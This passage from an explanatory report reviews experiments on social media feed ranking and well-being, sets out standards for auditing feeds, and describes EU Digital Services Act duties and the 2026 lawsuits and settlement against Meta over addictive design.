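Reordering posts is less drastic than hiding them. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. They tested three of the entries and two of their own algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal feeds.

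The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level. Polarisation here means liking one's own party's supporters more than the other party's. A negative number means less polarisation, which is an improvement, but worse experience and well-being.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Reported experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
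| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
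| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

People became slightly less polarised. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their warmth towards their own side and the other side shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of 40. This change is significant only at the 10% level, although the broader index in the table meets the usual standard for significance. The study doesn't show which ranker works best, because the differences between them could be due to chance.

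The team measured experience by asking people whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. Answers became slightly worse overall, mainly because of two rankers that added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team hadn't tested the rankers enough on users, or that more news about the other side is depressing.

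Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These small changes amount to roughly 7% to 11%, because participants used each site for only a few minutes a day on their computers. One ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute, though. Nobody knows why the platforms differed, but the increase on X suggests that a company's current ranking doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there.

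The average effect on well-being was almost exactly zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.03 SD). The study could have missed a small harm or benefit, but probably not one as large as 0.15 SD. The ranker that moved toxic posts down also didn't reduce well-being by more than about 0.05 SD. This result seems to conflict with the toxicity experiment, which used related software and had some of the same researchers, but two differences may explain why. People who scroll far enough can still see a demoted post, and Stray and colleagues asked how often people felt cheerful, calm and rested, not about symptoms of anxiety and depression.

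### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

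| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | No clear change |
| Polarisation and party loyalty | No clear change | No clear change |
| Well-being | No clear change | No clear change |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and more sympathetic to Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. These changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

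Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news outlets, and those who switched to it began following more conservative activists. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so part of its influence remains. This could also explain why switching off the algorithms had no political effects in the large Facebook and Instagram experiment mentioned earlier.

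Another possible explanation is that the participants who had been using the chronological feed were easier to influence. They made up only 24% of the sample and had chosen that feed themselves. They were older and better educated than the others, and although the researchers adjusted for such differences, there may have been others that nobody measured. Either way, an auditor who only switches an algorithm off may conclude that it never had any effect. The results also apply only to X's algorithm as it was in 2023.

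### Leaving the platform altogether

Other researchers have tested the effect of having access to a platform at all. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

Two larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with those who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

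Since the control group also left for a week, these figures measure the effect of about five extra weeks away. All of these experiments took place shortly before elections, when feeds may be more unpleasant than usual. Someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay may miss invitations and news, so the figures don't measure what would happen if everyone left.

### How these results fit together

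The same person can feel better after leaving Facebook and worse after toxic posts are filtered from their feed, because deactivation removes everything, good and bad, while a filter removes only part of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that contact with friends on a platform adds 0.20 SD to a user's well-being, while lost sleep and envy of other people's lives take away 0.26 SD. Leaving the platform then improves well-being by 0.06 SD. A filter that hides toxic posts might remove half of the contact and none of the envy or lost sleep, which would lower well-being by 0.10 SD.

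A new ranking changes less than either, because most of a user's friends, habits and notifications stay the same. So it isn't surprising that the ranking experiments found no clear effect on well-being, even when they changed opinions or time spent. The Bluesky feeds likewise changed people's enjoyment and their beliefs about others.

Averages can also hide harm to people who react badly. In the toxicity experiment, the estimated harm rose from 0.05 SD among the quarter of participants with the fewest symptoms at the start to 0.22 SD among the quarter with the most. That difference could be due to chance because each quarter contained only about 166 people. To measure effects on a vulnerable tenth of users as precisely as effects on users in general, an auditor would need a random sample ten times as large, so it is cheaper to recruit extra people from that group.

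The browser-extension experiments all changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept posting as before. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, no one would be left out of conversations their friends could see, so the loneliness might disappear. People might also write more politely once insults no longer reached an audience. Publishers, though, would look for new ways to get attention, as they did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, but they acknowledge that their design can't test this.

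A platform could test it by assigning whole communities, such as towns or language groups, to the old or new system. This takes more participants because people in the same community tend to resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed in each community, and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that lies between communities. With 100 people per community and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 2, so the figure of 17,800 people in the earlier table rises to about 35,400, in 354 communities. Only the company could easily run such a test.

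### What to track and what counts as failure

A small study will usually show "no significant effect" even if a feed does harm, so that result is not enough to pass the feed as safe. The auditor should decide in advance how much harm would be unacceptable, for example a loss of 0.05 SD in well-being. The new feed passes if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. It fails if the data show a clear loss that could exceed the limit. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive and needs more people.

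By this standard, the five rankers together pass on well-being, since the data exclude a loss of more than 0.04 SD. Hiding toxic posts fails because symptoms rose by between 0.05 and 0.25 SD. The result for turning on X's algorithm is inconclusive, because the best estimate is a loss of 0.03 SD but the true effect could be anything from a gain of about 0.04 SD to a loss of about 0.10 SD. With a stricter limit of 0.03 SD, the result for the rankers would be inconclusive too.

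| Outcome | How to measure it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, depression and life satisfaction | The same questionnaires before the change and after three and six months | A loss beyond the limit set in advance |
| Loneliness | Questions about feeling isolated or left out | People feel lonelier, even if they say the feed is more pleasant |
| Experiences on the platform | Questions about useful posts, meaningful contact and upsetting posts | Bad experiences increase or good ones become rarer |
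| Vulnerable users | Separate large samples of groups named in advance, such as teenagers and people with existing symptoms | Any of these groups is harmed, even if the average improves |
| Targets of abuse | Surveys in whole communities with the old or new system | People receive more abuse or stop posting because of it |
| Political attitudes | Questions about opponents and current issues, after turning the feature on as well as off | Hostility grows, or opinions shift in a direction the platform didn't disclose |
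| Engagement | Activity logs | Use rises while well-being falls |

The groups and limits in this table are choices about whose welfare matters and how much risk is acceptable, so the company should publish them before the test starts. It should also keep a small random group on the old feed for a year or more after the launch. If publishers or users adapt to the new system in harmful ways, comparing that group with everyone else may reveal effects that a six-week test missed. The comparison will be imperfect, because the old feed will also show whatever publishers produce after the launch.

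## What courts and regulators require platforms to show

A company that tests whether its feed harms users has no general duty to publish the results. The European Union requires large platforms to look for risks and report on them regularly. In the United States, the public learned much of what it knows about companies' own research through lawsuits by people and states.

### What EU law asks for

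The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal posts, harm to minors and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. The assessment must cover both the recommendation and moderation systems.

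Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and changing their algorithms. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) adds that companies must pay particular attention to how these measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The Act doesn't forbid ranking by engagement. It also doesn't prescribe a way to measure well-being, so one company could run a six-month experiment while another reviews published research.

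Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, which criteria matter most in choosing what people see and why some count for more than others. They don't have to publish the weights. In the earlier example of the garden photographs and the political jibe, cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1 reversed the order of the two posts. The platform could truthfully have written "replies count for more than likes" both before and after the cut, because a like was worth only 0.5.

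Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed complies. A list of the most popular posts in the country could too, even though it ranks posts by engagement.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give the author a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post because they consider it illegal or against their terms. The statement must give the facts, the law or rule involved, and any use of software to find or judge the post. But a company that demotes "borderline" posts it officially allows may argue that it doesn't have to explain why, and authors get no explanation when a post ranks low because the model predicts few clicks.

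Under Article 20, the author then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

### Error rates without a definition

Article 15 requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must do so every six months and, under Article 42, give separate figures for each official EU language. Separate figures make it harder for a platform to hide poor performance in Estonian behind good performance in English, but the requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Hindi, which aren't official EU languages.

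The Act doesn't specify which error rate to report. The original filter on the invented platform made 87,500 mistakes on 10 million posts, or about 0.9%, but 44% of its flags were wrong and it missed 38% of the violations. A company could call any of these percentages its error rate. By the first measure, a filter that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 1%.

Article 37 also requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor has access to data and premises to check whether the company complies with the Act, but the company can remove confidential information from the published report. Article 40 lets regulators ask how a platform's algorithms work and how the company tested them. Approved researchers can also apply for internal data to study the risks, although a company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets.

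### The Commission's cases on addictive design

The European Commission has applied these duties to feed designs that keep people scrolling. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. According to the Commission, infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive scrolling in the two-selves model. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

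Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the European Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July. The findings concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission: Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion. That is 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, the most the Act allows.

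Preliminary findings are closer to a formal accusation than to a ruling, though some headlines said that Meta had violated the Act. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission may accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a feature harmed a particular person, because the duty on platforms is to assess and reduce risks.

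### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

An individual who sues for injury in the United States has to prove harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and she blamed the apps' design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than particular posts.

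The jury awarded her $6 million. techyes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok* (2026) reports that Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial and that more than 1,000 similar lawsuits await the outcome of a later test case. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

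A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found against Meta in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general. The award was $375 million, according to techyes. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* gives the New Mexico penalties as $1 billion, apparently the sum of the two amounts, rounded up.

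### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the claims before trial because the two sides disputed important facts.

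Meta settled eight days after the trial began. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day for the 29 states in her case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement also halted the trial in Tennessee's case against Meta. Individuals, schools and school districts can still sue.

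*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the settlement over ten years. Each year's share is less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta says it will pay 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount.

The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. An auditor would need further evidence to tell whether they help:

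| Term for users under 18 | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit | Whether teenagers spend the saved time on other apps |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | Whether they sleep more |
| No notifications at night or during the school day | Whether they open the app less often without being prompted |
| No like counts or cosmetic-surgery filters | Whether they feel better about their bodies |
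| A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful posts within six hours | Whether the decisions are correct |
| The option of a non-personalised feed | How many choose it, and how they feel after several months |

The reporting target measures only speed, so Meta could meet it by rejecting nearly every report within an hour. The feed option may also have little effect if few teenagers choose it. Stocktonia reports a call for Meta to make it the default for teenagers, and notes that Instagram showed posts in reverse chronological order until 2016. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 57% that year, which the article partly attributes to the change. But other things changed too, so the figure doesn't show how much revenue Meta would lose by switching back.

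An independent auditor will assess whether Meta complies and how well the measures work. The auditor will have access to data, systems and staff, but not to confidential communications with lawyers that are covered by legal privilege. At the approval hearing, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. If a company can classify research as legal advice, the auditor may never see it. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will get summaries.

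### What the litigation disclosed

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company consistently put profits before safety. He said it focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being, because it makes no money from people who stop using them.

Evidence in the Los Angeles trial supported the same conclusion. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set goals of increasing time spent on the app by at least 10%. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since changed its approach. The emails show that time spent was once an explicit target, but they don't show how the company weighs it today.

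Court filings also revealed an internal Meta study of well-being, Reuters reported in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020 said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and said it did so because the method was flawed. The objection has some force, since people know when they have left an app and may report feeling better because they expect to. But it also applies to the published deactivation experiments, and Meta could have published its own results with a warning about this flaw.

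Meta denies that it must choose between safety and profit. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in Los Angeles that protecting minors is good for profits in the long run. That may be true if parents trust the app more and teenagers keep using it as adults. But under the settlement, the daily limit falls from two hours to one only if other platforms agree to similar terms, which suggests that Meta expects strict limits to send users to its competitors. Meta's long-term experiments could show whether the gains from trust and retention are larger than the losses to competitors.

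The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify in Oakland, so the public learned less than it would have from a full trial. But the states got changes to the apps much sooner than they could have expected if the case had gone through years of appeals.

### Separating design from speech

The plaintiffs focused on design partly because American law makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The First Amendment also protects a platform's own editorial choices.

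One objection to the verdicts is that the posts cause the harm, since nobody would keep scrolling through dull ones. On this view, liability for infinite scroll amounts to liability for delivering speech. The plaintiffs can answer that some features can do harm whatever the posts are about, such as a notification that wakes a child at two in the morning.

For some features, an experiment can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the content. If a platform turns off autoplay for a random group but offers everyone the same videos, the difference between the groups comes from autoplay. The effect of ranking is harder to separate because a different ranking shows people different posts. A court could therefore accept claims about notifications and still reject claims about the feed algorithm.

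In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make protected editorial choices when they apply their own content standards to a feed. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed ranked purely by engagement would be one of these, but Facebook and X also use their rules to exclude or demote posts, so they can argue that the whole feed is editorial.

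Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges a related law, California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. An appeals court had ruled that Meta itself must take part in any challenge to how the restrictions apply to it. Because Meta agreed to the terms of its settlement with the states, no court had to decide whether a state could constitutionally impose them.

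Broader liability could also harm users whom the lawsuits don't represent. Stronger limits for teenagers require platforms to identify which users are teenagers, and privacy experts have warned against stricter age checks. A company that fears lawsuits may remove features that help isolated people find support.

### Proving that a platform caused harm

Because the case was civil, the Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in one woman's problems. Studies of average users, such as the deactivation experiments, can't answer that question about an individual. Evidence of heavy use isn't enough either, since a teenager may turn to an app because she is already depressed.

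Another gap between the research and the verdict is that those experiments measured what happened when adults left a platform altogether, so they provide little evidence about how infinite scroll or autoplay affects a child. Testing one feature on teenagers would be much better evidence, and the companies can run such a test far more easily than anyone else.

Claims that a company deceived the public need different evidence. A state can compare what Meta said about safety with what its staff knew, even if scientists still disagree about how much harm the apps do. This is one reason not to read the settlement as a scientific finding. Another is that companies settle to avoid risk. Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible.

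### Evidence still inside the companies

Neither EU law nor the settlement asks for everything an auditor needs:

| What an auditor needs | EU law | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| How the ranking affects well-being | A yearly risk assessment, with no set method | An assessment of how well the measures for teenagers work |
| How many violating posts the filter misses | An error rate that the Act doesn't define | None in the announced terms |
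| How many wrongful removals nobody appeals | The same undefined error rate | None in the announced terms |
| Where the filter's training labels come from | Regulators can ask | None in the announced terms |
| Original data, not just a summary | Auditors and regulators have access, and approved researchers can apply | The auditor has access, except to privileged material |

Old A/B tests are probably the most valuable evidence that companies have not released, especially tests in which engagement rose and survey answers got worse. Companies also hold the results of any long-term experiments in which they kept some users on an older feed. To evaluate moderation, outsiders need estimates of recall (the share of harmful posts that filters catch) from random audit samples, and the share of training labels that came from software.

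Documents from lawsuits can't fill these gaps, because lawyers choose them to win a case. An email about increasing the time users spend on a platform is good evidence of what an executive wanted. But to find out what happened to users, an auditor needs the results of every relevant experiment, including those that helped neither side's case.
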